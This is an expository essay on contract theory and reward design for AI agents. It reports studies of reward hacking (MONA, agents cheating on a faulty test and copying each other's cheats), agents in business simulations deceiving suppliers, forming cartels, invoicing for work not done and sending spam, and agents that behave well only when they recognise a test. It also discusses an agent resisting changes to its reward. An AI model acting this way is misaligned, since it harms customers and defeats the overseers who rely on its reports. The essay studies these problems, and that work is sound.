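A constraint can sometimes rule out split votes without memory. The designer can keep a second score, which goes up by 1 for a vote in favour at the first meeting and down by 1 for a vote in favour at the second, and require it to average zero. If the meetings are equally frequent, FF and AA satisfy this and the split policies don't. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies. The restriction to deterministic policies is important because an agent that tosses a coin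 before each vote also averages zero, but splits its votes half the time.

Constraints can also express limits that no single reward can. Suppose three policies have these average results, and the board wants as much profit as possible with at most one breach a year.

| Policy | Profit | Breaches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 0 |
| Moderate | 6 | 1 |
| Bold | 10 | 2 |

The board prefers the moderate policy. If the reward is profit minus a penalty for each breach, the moderate policy earns a higher reward than the cautious one only if the penalty is below 4, and a higher reward than the bold one only if the penalty is above 4. At exactly 4, all three earn the same reward.

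Apart from trivial cases, no reward function ranks all policies as the constraint does. Skalse and Abate prove that if one did, some weighted sum of profit and breaches would too, and no weighted sum does. The designer could still make the moderate policy optimal by rewarding its particular actions, but would have to know those actions first. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment.

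### Rewarding a model that starts with habits

A language model is a policy too, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Developers usually start from a base model that already writes fluently, and they penalise the trained model for moving far from it. The penalty works like the private cost of the green-bond investor, who wanted compensation for leaving a preferred holding.

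With the standard form of this penalty, the trained model gives a response *y* a probability proportional to

$$P_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where *r*(*y*) is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use this formula to show that the user's true preferences may not make the best reward. In their example, the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If β = 1 and the developer uses these values as rewards, the trained model gives the neutral answer 23% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise this to 69%, and the user's average value rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

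By the same formula, reducing the probability of the slanted answer to 1% requires a reward gap of about 6.8, and reducing it to one in a million requires a gap of 16. No finite gap reduces it to zero. This kind of training can make forbidden conduct rare, but a developer who needs an absolute ban has to block the conduct another way.

Very large rewards are risky because the reward usually comes from another model that makes mistakes, and stronger training exploits those mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the reward. They prove that the best capped reward gives the maximum to every response the user values above a certain threshold, which is the average value the user ends up getting, and nothing to responses below it. In their tests, GPT-4 judged the resulting answers at least as good as those from each competing method more than 66% of the time on average. The tests mainly covered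 methods that steer a trained model as it writes, without retraining it.

### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

A developer training a model to solve maths problems can score the final answer or each step of the reasoning. Scoring the answer is easy when the correct one is known, but a model that reaches it through bad reasoning gets the same score as one that reasons soundly. The bonus for success had the same weakness, because it rewarded the shortcut as well as honest work. Scoring the steps serves the same purpose as the inspection, and also gives the model feedback on where it went wrong.

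Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed this kind of step-by-step feedback in 2022, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. A model can sometimes use an early step to make a later one easier to pass. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found that scoring every step does not prevent this if training still maximises the total score.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. One score measures whether the tests are correct, and the other measures how many of them the program passes.

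| First step | Score for tests | Score for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Easy tests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

A model trained on the total score learns to write easy tests, but it writes thorough ones if the first score alone determines the reward for the first step.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses the second approach. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step *i* maximises

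$$r(s_i,a_i)+E\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

while MONA drops the sum and replaces it with an overseer's judgement:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work. The principal in Hermalin and Katz's model, who saw the agent's action and offered a wage before the result was known, also paid for what the action was likely to achieve.

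### How well approval works

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings, using the same scores for both methods. In the first, the programming task, models with ordinary training got high scores by writing correct but overly simple tests, and their programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Models trained with MONA scored lower but wrote better programs. The researchers repeated each method ten times.

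In the second setting, a model had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The researchers built the data so that a rule based on cash flow was right 70% of the time and one based on nationality was always right. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. With ordinary training, changing the nationality on an application greatly reduced accuracy, so the model was still using it. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model did about as well as is possible without that information.

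Training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal what the monitor penalises. But this experiment is weak evidence that the penalty caused the concealment, because the researchers got similar results when they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

In the third setting, an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole on a grid. A camera ends the task when it detects this, but the agent can block the camera with a block and then score twice. The second score adds 1 and each extra step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera raises the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera. An agent trained with MONA did not, because blocking it earned no immediate reward and no approval from the overseer.

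The overseer has to base approval on a forecast of the result rather than the actual result. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten application, the use of nationality returned. An overseer who waits for the outcome rewards any plan that succeeds, including plans they would have rejected in advance.

Three other limits matter for a principal with a ban:

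- MONA does nothing about misconduct that takes a single step. If buying the forbidden asset brings an immediate reward, the agent will buy it unless the approval score counts against it.
- The agent still has a reason to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.
- The agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that MONA could produce a move like one that the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which experts at first took for a blunder.

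Because of this drawback, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought better monitoring was enough for those, and meant MONA for systems whose plans people can't check.

The overseer in the grid experiments was also unusually good, because it used a score computed from a policy that already behaved correctly, sometimes with noise added. A real overseer would have to learn what to approve from examples. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested a learned overseer in the same grid. One model estimated the chance that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it was part of cheating, and the approval score was the first estimate minus the second.

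| Training | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication. The last row comes from a run of only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and the agent usually failed to complete the task. An agent that rarely gets a block into the hole has had little chance to discover that it could score twice. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, and much longer runs would be needed to show whether the agent starts cheating as it becomes more capable.

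## Delegating management to AI agents: proposals and observed behaviour

A firm that uses an AI agent gives it instructions, limits what it may do and checks some of its work, but usually doesn't train the underlying model. If another company runs the model, the firm also has to decide how to pay that company.

### A manager between the client and the AI

*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for a setting much like the fund's. A client hires a wealth manager, who has an AI system recommend a portfolio and a level of service. The manager is therefore the client's agent and the AI's principal. Kurz and colleagues assume that the AI has no interests of its own and maximises whatever objective it receives, so the manager needs to write the right objective but doesn't need to design pay for the AI.

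The manager has a stake in the recommendation because each level of service brings in a different fee and requires a different amount of staff time. If the objective included only the client's interests, the manager's interests would still influence which services were offered, but a reviewer couldn't see how. Kurz and colleagues therefore want the objective to include both parties' interests, with an explicit weight on each.

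The client's mandate comes first. The AI discards every option that breaks the law or the mandate, and makes no recommendation if it lacks information that the service requires. It also discards options that leave either party worse off than a reference service, such as holding cash for a low fee. From the remaining options it picks the *a* that maximises

$$\lambda V_C(a)+(1-\lambda)V_W(a),\qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

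where *V*<sub>C</sub> is the value to the client, *V*<sub>W</sub> the value to the wealth manager, and λ the client's weight.

This client can care about conduct for its own sake. If the mandate bans an asset, no gain to either party can justify holding it, just as no gain could offset the board's infinite penalty. Some preferences also have to be written into the mandate because no weight can express them. A compromise between the two parties can score below some alternative at every weight, much as no penalty could make the moderate policy of allowing one breach a year the best choice.

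The weight λ is easy to misread because its meaning depends on the units. In their simulation, Kurz and colleagues measured the client's value in units of 10% of the client's wealth and the manager's in units of 1%. A euro for the manager therefore counts as much as 10(1 − λ)/λ euros for the client. At λ = 0.9 that is 1.11 euros, so moving a euro from the client to the manager raises the score. The table compares the AI's choice with the best option for the client.

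| Client's situation | λ | Client euros per manager euro | Client's loss | Manager's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a business | 0.95 | 0.53 | €0 | €0 |
| Retirement | 0.90 | 1.11 | €1,190 | €3,062 |
| Debt in a foreign currency | 0.85 | 1.76 | €2,264 | €10,381 |
| Concentrated holdings | 0.98 | 0.20 | €1,178 | €6,656 |

Kurz and colleagues propose a further check for such losses. A recommendation that causes the client a loss would go forward for approval only with evidence of some other benefit to the client that is at least as large. The last three recommendations in the table would all need such evidence. Kurz and colleagues tried this check only on small constructed examples, not in the simulation.

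The simulation tested the effect of losing information on the way to the AI. It used eight decisions, two for each of four invented clients, one with the client's original debt and one with the corrected debt. When the AI had no information about the debts, two of its choices left the client without enough ready money. When it had no information about the manager's costs and staffing, two choices required more supervision than the manager could provide. When it received a client weight of 0.35 instead of the agreed weight, four choices changed. All four still complied with the mandate, so a check for breaches would have missed them.

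Kurz and colleagues also gave a language model the same objective in three differently worded sets of instructions. It reached the specified decision in all 32 cases with each set. But calculators gave the model the results of every option, and other software blocked recommendations that lacked support, so the test is weak evidence of how a model with more freedom would behave.

Clients also did badly under decisions that had scored well when they were made. When Kurz and colleagues ran the simulation with the actual exchange rates and bond yields of 2022, clients ended up about €78,000 worse off on average than with the reference service, which held cash. The managers earned about €8,800 more than they would have from that service. The returns on growth assets were invented, and no real client has used the scheme.

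### Acceptable results from the wrong conduct

An AI agent may not stick to the objective it receives. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested 13 models as personal assistants that choose flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. The 32 fictional users made requests that revealed nothing about their wealth, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". The agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. In most conditions it could look up the user's profile or read their emails, which gave clues about the user's wealth.

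Over 325,000 experiments, eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance.

A rich traveller may well want a better seat, so these gaps don't prove that the agents acted against anyone's wishes. The gaps are harder to excuse when users asked for the cheapest flight. Given the same list, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything against price, so a user who received a valid ticket at a plausible fare would have no reason to suspect that the agent had ignored the request.

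A maximum price in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is partly because the limit excluded the most expensive three-quarters of the list, which left little room for a gap. The result shows that most agents obey a numerical limit, but they may still be using what they know about the user's wealth.

Withholding the user's financial details removed most of the gap without restricting the choice. Withholding other details didn't narrow the gap, and sometimes widened it. Withholding employment details from GPT-5.5 increased its gap for insurance by 40%. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models then relied more on the remaining financial clues.

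Agents can also learn bad conduct from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to write programs, but one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

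Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents in teams without it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence did much the same harm as a bonus for output, even though the agents were not paid and the instructions still banned cheating.

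Cheating then spread quickly. In the shared record, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Inspection deterred cheating much less than the theory would suggest. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record then cheated. In the earlier example with flags, inspection works because a flagged agent loses pay. These agents had no pay to lose, and the rejected work still showed them how to pass the test. A principal with several agents may therefore need to hide rejected work from them.

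Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where no work carried an "accepted" label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

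Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. For a task like this, a principal might gain more by choosing the right model than by rewriting the instructions. But all the tasks involved programming with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat.

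### Running a business for the highest balance

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved less well when its job was to make money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. The principal here cares only about output. Andon Labs also reports how the models behaved, but this doesn't affect the score.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September for three new models. Each model started with $500 and ran the business six times.

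| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

None of the three models colluded on prices when they competed with each other, though some earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol proposing a minimum price to its rivals and soon selling below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored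 complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5 averaged $11,182, a record at the time.

These results don't show that misconduct raises earnings. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but it points out that at its highest effort setting the model had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which could explain the lower earnings. Claude Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still made less than Claude Opus 5, so a principal can't tell from an agent's balance whether the agent behaved well or badly.

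In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 in real money, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. The researchers cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. None of the seven businesses had any revenue.

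Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, also uses real businesses, but with rules of conduct. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, lists rules that ban unsolicited messages and require easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 businesses lost money.

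GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, without making a sale. Over such a short period, a ranking by profit favours an agent that does almost nothing. The earlier shortcut example had a similar problem, since a principal who makes the shortcut impossible still has to give the agent a reason to prefer honest work to idling.

### Paying a company for AI work

When another company runs the model, pay matters again. The customer sees the answer but not which model produced it or how much computing it took, so the provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. Providers also usually charge by the token, a small unit of text, which rewards them for long answers.

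Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, instead pay the provider a share α of what the answer is worth. If the provider spends *x* tokens on a model, the accuracy is

$$q(x)=M\,(1-e^{-kx}),$$

where *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach and *k* is how quickly it gets there. Let *c* be the cost of a token, measured in points of accuracy, and let τ = *c*/(*Mk*). A provider whose share is τ or less won't spend any tokens on that model. With a larger share, the provider's best choice is

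$$x^*=\frac1k\ln\frac{\alpha}{\tau},\qquad\text{which gives an accuracy of } M\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\alpha}\Big).$$

The customer keeps a fraction 1 − α of the value. For a given model, the customer ends up with the most value when α = √τ.

The difficulty is that the provider also chooses the model. Suppose a weak model has *M* = 60 and τ = 0.04, and a strong one has *M* = 90 and τ = 0.09. A customer who could insist on the strong model would offer 30%, get an accuracy of 63 and keep 44.1. The formulas give these results when the choice is hidden:

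| Provider's share | Model used | Accuracy | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Weak | 48.0 | 38.4 |
| 30% | Weak | 52.0 | 36.4 |
| 41.6% | Strong | 70.5 | 41.2 |

At 30%, the provider still earns more from the weak model, so the customer pays more than necessary for poor work. The provider switches at about 41.6%, and the customer does best by offering exactly that.

Sreenivas and Larson estimated these accuracy curves for six pairs of openly available models, using mathematics problems and questions from many academic subjects. They then had two simple learning programs play the customer and the provider. The programs settled on shares, models and token budgets close to the predicted ones. Both parties were simulated, so an actual provider might behave differently.

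This customer cares only about accuracy. Suppose another customer also cares how the provider achieves it, because using the strong model means sending confidential files to a company the customer distrusts. If this does harm worth *D* points, the strong model is worth 41.2 − *D* to the customer. If *D* is more than 2.8, the customer should offer 20%, and the provider will use the weak model.

A lower share doesn't always stop the provider from using the unwanted model. Sreenivas and Larson show that if the more accurate model also has the lower τ, the provider never prefers the other model, whatever the share. A customer who objects to the more accurate model then needs some evidence of which model the provider used.

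*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts in which the customer first makes a cheap check, such as the length of an answer or a few tests of a program, and then decides whether to pay for a closer evaluation. The cost of that evaluation can cancel the whole benefit of delegating. In one of the paper's examples, a good model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, while a bad model costs and is worth nothing. The cheap check gives no information, and the closer evaluation costs 1. To get the good model, the customer has to pay 1 to the provider and 1 for the evaluation, which leaves no gain.

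The customer can spend less on evaluation by inspecting answers at random, but no contract is best, because rarer inspections with a larger prize always leave the customer with more. If the customer evaluates one answer in ten and pays 10 if it is good, the provider still expects to receive 1, inspections cost only 0.1 on average, and the customer keeps 0.9. Evaluating one answer in a hundred and paying 100 leaves the customer with 0.99.

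Saig and colleagues find this unrealistic and consider two restrictions. The first is that the customer can't commit in advance to a rate of inspection. The second is that an inspected answer can never earn more than an uninspected one. In this example, the second restriction removes the whole advantage of random inspection, so the customer again keeps nothing.

Even without random inspection, finding the best contract is NP-hard in general, and so is getting within any fixed factor of it. The problem is manageable when there are only a few models to choose from, or when the two evaluations are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model. In the second case, the best contract needs to pay for only one combination of results. In tests with data on question answering and programming, contracts that adapted to the first result did better than those that didn't.

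This customer, like Sreenivas and Larson's, cares about the quality of the answer. The closer evaluation measures that quality better but can't distinguish between two models whose answers are equally good. Saig and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work in which the principal pays to learn the agent's action, which here is the choice of model. That kind of inspection would suit a customer who objects to a particular model.

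### Whether language models respond to payoffs

These contracts pay companies, which can be expected to want money. It is less clear whether terms addressed to a model itself have any effect.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two models 240 times on 60 personal-assistant tasks. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on the models' success rate (*p* = 0.62), though a test of this size could miss a small one. A policy that changed the resources the agents received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su treats these resources as an incentive, but the result doesn't show that the agents were trying to earn them, because extra computing power may improve an agent's performance either way.

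Promised rewards may do little for a model that is already doing its best, but they can still affect which action it chooses. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game based on Holmström's theory of teams. A model can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35. Alternatively, it can give up that reward and pay a cost *k* to discover a danger facing its partner. In the simplest version, helping always earns the team a reward of 1, and the model receives a share α of it. Helping is better for the model when

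$$\alpha>0.35+k.$$

If *k* is 0.10, the model gains from helping only if its share is more than 45%. Below that, helping still benefits the team but leaves the model worse off.

Three of the five models tested in this version switched to helping close to the predicted point. When their share rose from just too small to just large enough, GPT-5.6 Sol went from never helping to always helping, Nemotron-3 Ultra from helping in none of 405 decisions to 404 of 405, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 15% to 100%.

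Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping was against its own interest, and Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46%. Both models had correctly identified which choice gave them the higher reward, and they sometimes mentioned protecting the partner when explaining their choices. A principal who assumed they cared only about the reward would have offered far more than necessary.

Claude Fable 5 was much less generous when it played the full game with another AI agent instead of a scripted partner. It chose to discover the danger 56% of the time when this was free and 6% when it cost 0.15. Its behaviour in one setting was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another. The payoffs in both versions were numbers in a text, so a model that acts on them may be following what it interprets as instructions rather than pursuing the reward.

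An agent that maximises its payoff can still choose badly if it misunderstands its surroundings. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that is wrong about where its actions will lead. In simulations, the principal had to promise such an agent more, but ended up paying less than the agent expected. In the paper's method, the principal starts with a list of possible mistaken beliefs and works out from the agent's choices which one the agent holds. This works only if the agent's actual belief, or something close to it, is on the list.

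## Where AI agents differ from hired agents

Economists developed contract theory for people and firms, and many of its results rest on assumptions that fit people better than software. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the theory also applies to language-model agents, because they can know things their principals don't and pursue goals of their own. But the usual remedies work only if the principal knows what the agent wants and can offer pay or penalties the agent cares about.

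### What the agent wants

An employer takes a worker's tastes as given and designs pay around them, whereas the developer of an AI agent can try to change the agent's tastes. Instead of paying a human fund manager to stay out of the forbidden asset, a board could in principle have a developer train an AI manager with no inclination to buy it.

In practice, developers can't directly specify a model's preferences. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points out that a language model first learns to predict text, that later training alters it in complicated ways, and that the resulting preferences are often opaque. The principal in contract theory knows the agent's utility function but can't change it, whereas a developer can influence a model's preferences through training but often doesn't know what they are.

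One can also ask whether a model has preferences at all. Bergemann and colleagues suggest reading "preferences" modestly, as shorthand for consistent choices. If an agent's choices are consistent enough, the theory can treat it as maximising something, whether or not it wants anything. But preferences measured with one prompt may not hold with another. Claude Fable 5 nearly always helped a scripted partner at its own expense, but was much less generous towards another AI agent.

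### Pay, refusal and punishment

A wage motivates a worker who wants and expects it. Rewards in reinforcement learning only adjust the model, and they usually stop when training ends. A model that earned high rewards for honest work may keep working honestly out of something like habit, or it may have acquired a different aim that happened to score well in training but leads to different behavior afterwards. The developer cannot tell which from the training scores.

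In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) concludes that profit shares and performance pay are hard to apply to agents with no use for money. A developer could build an agent that values its own bank balance, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) see less of a problem and suggest replacing the wage in the models with something else the agent cares about, such as computing power. The math still works after this change, but someone has to show that a given agent cares about computing power, whereas an employer can assume that workers care about wages.

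Where rewards do govern behaviour, they are a stronger instrument than pay because they cost nothing. In the earlier example, an inspection flagged 10% of honest jobs and 11% of shortcuts. Enforcing honest work with that inspection required an average wage of 90, paid as 143 for each unflagged success, for work worth only 7. A developer can write 143 into a reward function as easily as 4. Limited liability no longer constrains the designer either. Bergemann and colleagues allow rewards of minus infinity, so a designer can use the severe punishments that Mirrlees found so effective and that hardly any employee would accept.

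Bergemann and colleagues prove that when rewards take this little to provide, a designer with several agents can bring about any behaviour the agents are capable of, provided that agents of different types hold different beliefs about one another. The designer scores each agent's report by how well it predicts the other agents' reports, and scales up the scores until an agent would lose more by lying than it could gain. Bergemann and colleagues treat this result as a benchmark. It requires the designer to know what each type of agent believes, which is a strong assumption when the designer doesn't know what the agents want.

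Their model also has no participation constraint. A language model can decline a request, but it has no better job to go to, so the principal needn't guarantee it a minimum payoff. The company that supplies the model does have other customers, and the constraint a user faces is that company's price. A very capable agent might have alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, consider an agent that would resist a change to its reward function, and suggest that its designers might have to buy it out, much as one party to a contract pays the other to accept new terms. They admit this is speculative.

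After deployment, an AI agent may be harder to punish than a hired one. A dishonest fund manager can lose the fee, the licence to trade and even personal freedom. Kolt points out that AI agents don't by default value money or liberty, and that shutting one down may harm whoever depends on it. So although a developer can punish an agent without limit during training, the user of the finished agent may have nothing to threaten it with.

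### Watching the agent

A firm can log what an AI agent does and run the same agent on the same job as often as it likes, which no employer can do with a person. Suppose again that an inspection flags 10% of honest jobs and 20% of shortcuts. One flag is weak evidence of a shortcut. Over 400 runs, however, an honest agent gets about 40 flags, with a standard deviation of 6, and an agent that takes the shortcut gets about 80, with a standard deviation of 8. A principal who infers a shortcut from more than 58 flags will misjudge either agent less than 1% of the time.

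This works only if the agent acts the same way in trials as on the job. Suppose that it takes the shortcut unless it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. The inspection then flags

$$0.9\times10\%+0.1\times20\%=11\%$$

of its test runs, and telling 11% from 10% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs instead of 400. If it recognises every test, no number of runs will help.

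Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways an agent could come to behave better under test. It may understand that the results affect what happens to it later, like an employee on probation. Or the behavior may result from selection, because developers retrain or withdraw models whose misconduct they detect, and the models that remain may be the ones that misbehave only when unobserved. Selection doesn't require the agent to understand anything, so evidence that a model doesn't reason about being tested isn't enough to rule selection out.

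Logs help only if someone can judge them. Kolt notes that AI agents may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and that principals often delegate a task because they lack the skill to do it, which also makes them poor judges of the agent's work. Other AI systems can read the logs, but they may have the same weaknesses as the agents they monitor.

### Copies, and more than one principal

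If two inspectors each miss 40% of shortcuts, independently of each other, only 16% will get past both, but two copies of one AI inspector with the same blind spots will still miss 40%. Agents that are copies of one model can also fail together. If 1,000 employees each have an independent 1% chance of stealing when an opportunity arises, the employer should expect about ten thefts. With 1,000 copies of a model facing the same opportunity, there may be a 99% chance of no thefts and a 1% chance of 1,000. The expected number is still ten, but a firm that could absorb ten thefts may not survive 1,000.

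Schemes that play agents off against each other also depend on differences between them. In one such scheme, Bergemann and colleagues have two agents each choose a number. The principal wants both numbers to equal θ, which only the agents know, while agent *i* wants θ + *b*<sub>i</sub>. The principal doesn't know the biases *b*₁ and *b*₂, but knows a rule linking them, under which the further one agent leans upwards, the further the other leans downwards. Each agent's reward depends on the gap between the two choices, and in equilibrium that gap is

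$$a_2-a_1=\eta\,(b_2-b_1),$$

where the designer sets η as small as it likes. The gap reveals the biases, and the rewards then cancel them. With biases of 0.2 and −0.2 and η = 0.1, the agents miss θ by 0.02 instead of 0.2. Two copies of one model have the same bias, so they choose the same number whatever that bias is. The gap is zero, and the principal learns nothing from it.

Copying can also help the principal. Carlier and Davidson observe that copying an AI system is much easier than training another worker, so AI agents may face stronger competition than workers do, which would limit what they can extract from a principal.

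The standard model has one principal, but an AI agent usually answers to both the developer who trained it and the user who gives it tasks, and often to a firm that deploys it under its own instructions. *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) argues in its abstract that training can't remove the resulting conflicts, because designers and agents don't correspond one to one and the many parties involved have different values. A user who can't retrain the model is in the same position as an ordinary employer. If the developer and the user have different target strategies, no reward function can make each strategy the agent's only best choice.

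### When aims and abilities are both unknown

In most contract models, the principal knows what the agent wants and what it can do, but not what it actually does. Bergemann and colleagues instead assume that the principal doesn't know what the agent wants or can do. An agent's *type* consists of the actions it can take, its payoffs, its beliefs about the world and the quality of its information. The principal knows only how likely each type is.

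The agent first reports on its type. The principal responds with a recommended plan and a reward for each action, and the agent then learns more about its situation and acts. The report can be a statement, a test score, a track record, behaviour during training, or anything else the principal sees before deciding what to allow.

The central assumption is that agents can hide abilities but can't fake them. An agent can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that is beyond it, so only a high score proves anything about its ability. This seems right when the agent has to carry out a task in front of the tester, but less so when the test's answers may have leaked.

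From this they derive a version of the *revelation principle*, a standard tool of mechanism design. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people with private information. Under the revelation principle, whatever a principal can achieve with any scheme, it can also achieve with one in which the agent reports its type truthfully and then follows the recommendation. Suppose that under some scheme one type of agent does best by failing a test and then choosing a particular plan. The principal can instead ask the agent for its type and promise to treat an agent that reports this type exactly as if it had failed the test. The agent then has nothing to gain by misreporting its type. The argument also requires that an agent able to pass for another type could have copied whatever that type did under the original scheme.

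A designer can use the principle to decide which schemes are worth searching, but it doesn't imply that real agents will be honest if asked. A suitable scheme must also deter an agent from misreporting its type and then disobeying the recommendation that follows.

Which behaviour can such a scheme bring about? Suppose a board has an AI agent that may be careful or reckless, and the board can't tell which. It wants a careful agent to run a large fund and a reckless agent to run a small one. Before any reward, the agent's payoffs are:

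| | Large fund | Small fund |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 6 | 4 |
| Reckless agent | 10 | 2 |

Let *r*<sub>L</sub> and *r*<sub>S</sub> be the rewards that come with the large and the small fund. The careful agent reports truthfully if

$$6+r_L\ \ge\ 4+r_S,\qquad\text{so } r_S-r_L\le 2,$$

and the reckless one if

$$2+r_S\ \ge\ 10+r_L,\qquad\text{so } r_S-r_L\ge 8.$$

No rewards satisfy both. Before rewards, the board's assignment gives the two types a total payoff of 6 + 2 = 8, and swapping the funds gives them 4 + 10 = 14. Both totals would include the same two rewards, so swapping gives the higher total whatever the rewards are.

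With more types, the designer has to check every loop in which each type takes the place of the next. If *U*<sub>t</sub>(*a*) is type *t*'s payoff from action *a*, and *a*(*t*) is the action intended for that type, the condition is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[U_{t_k}(a(t_k))-U_{t_k}(a(t_{k+1}))\big]\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every loop } t_1,\dots,t_K,\ t_{K+1}=t_1.$$

This condition is *cyclical monotonicity*. Rochet showed in 1987 that it is necessary and sufficient when every type can pass for every other. Bergemann and colleagues consider only loops in which each type can pass for the next, and add a similar test for what the agent learns after reporting. A linear program can quickly check the conditions for any fixed plan, but finding the best plan is harder.

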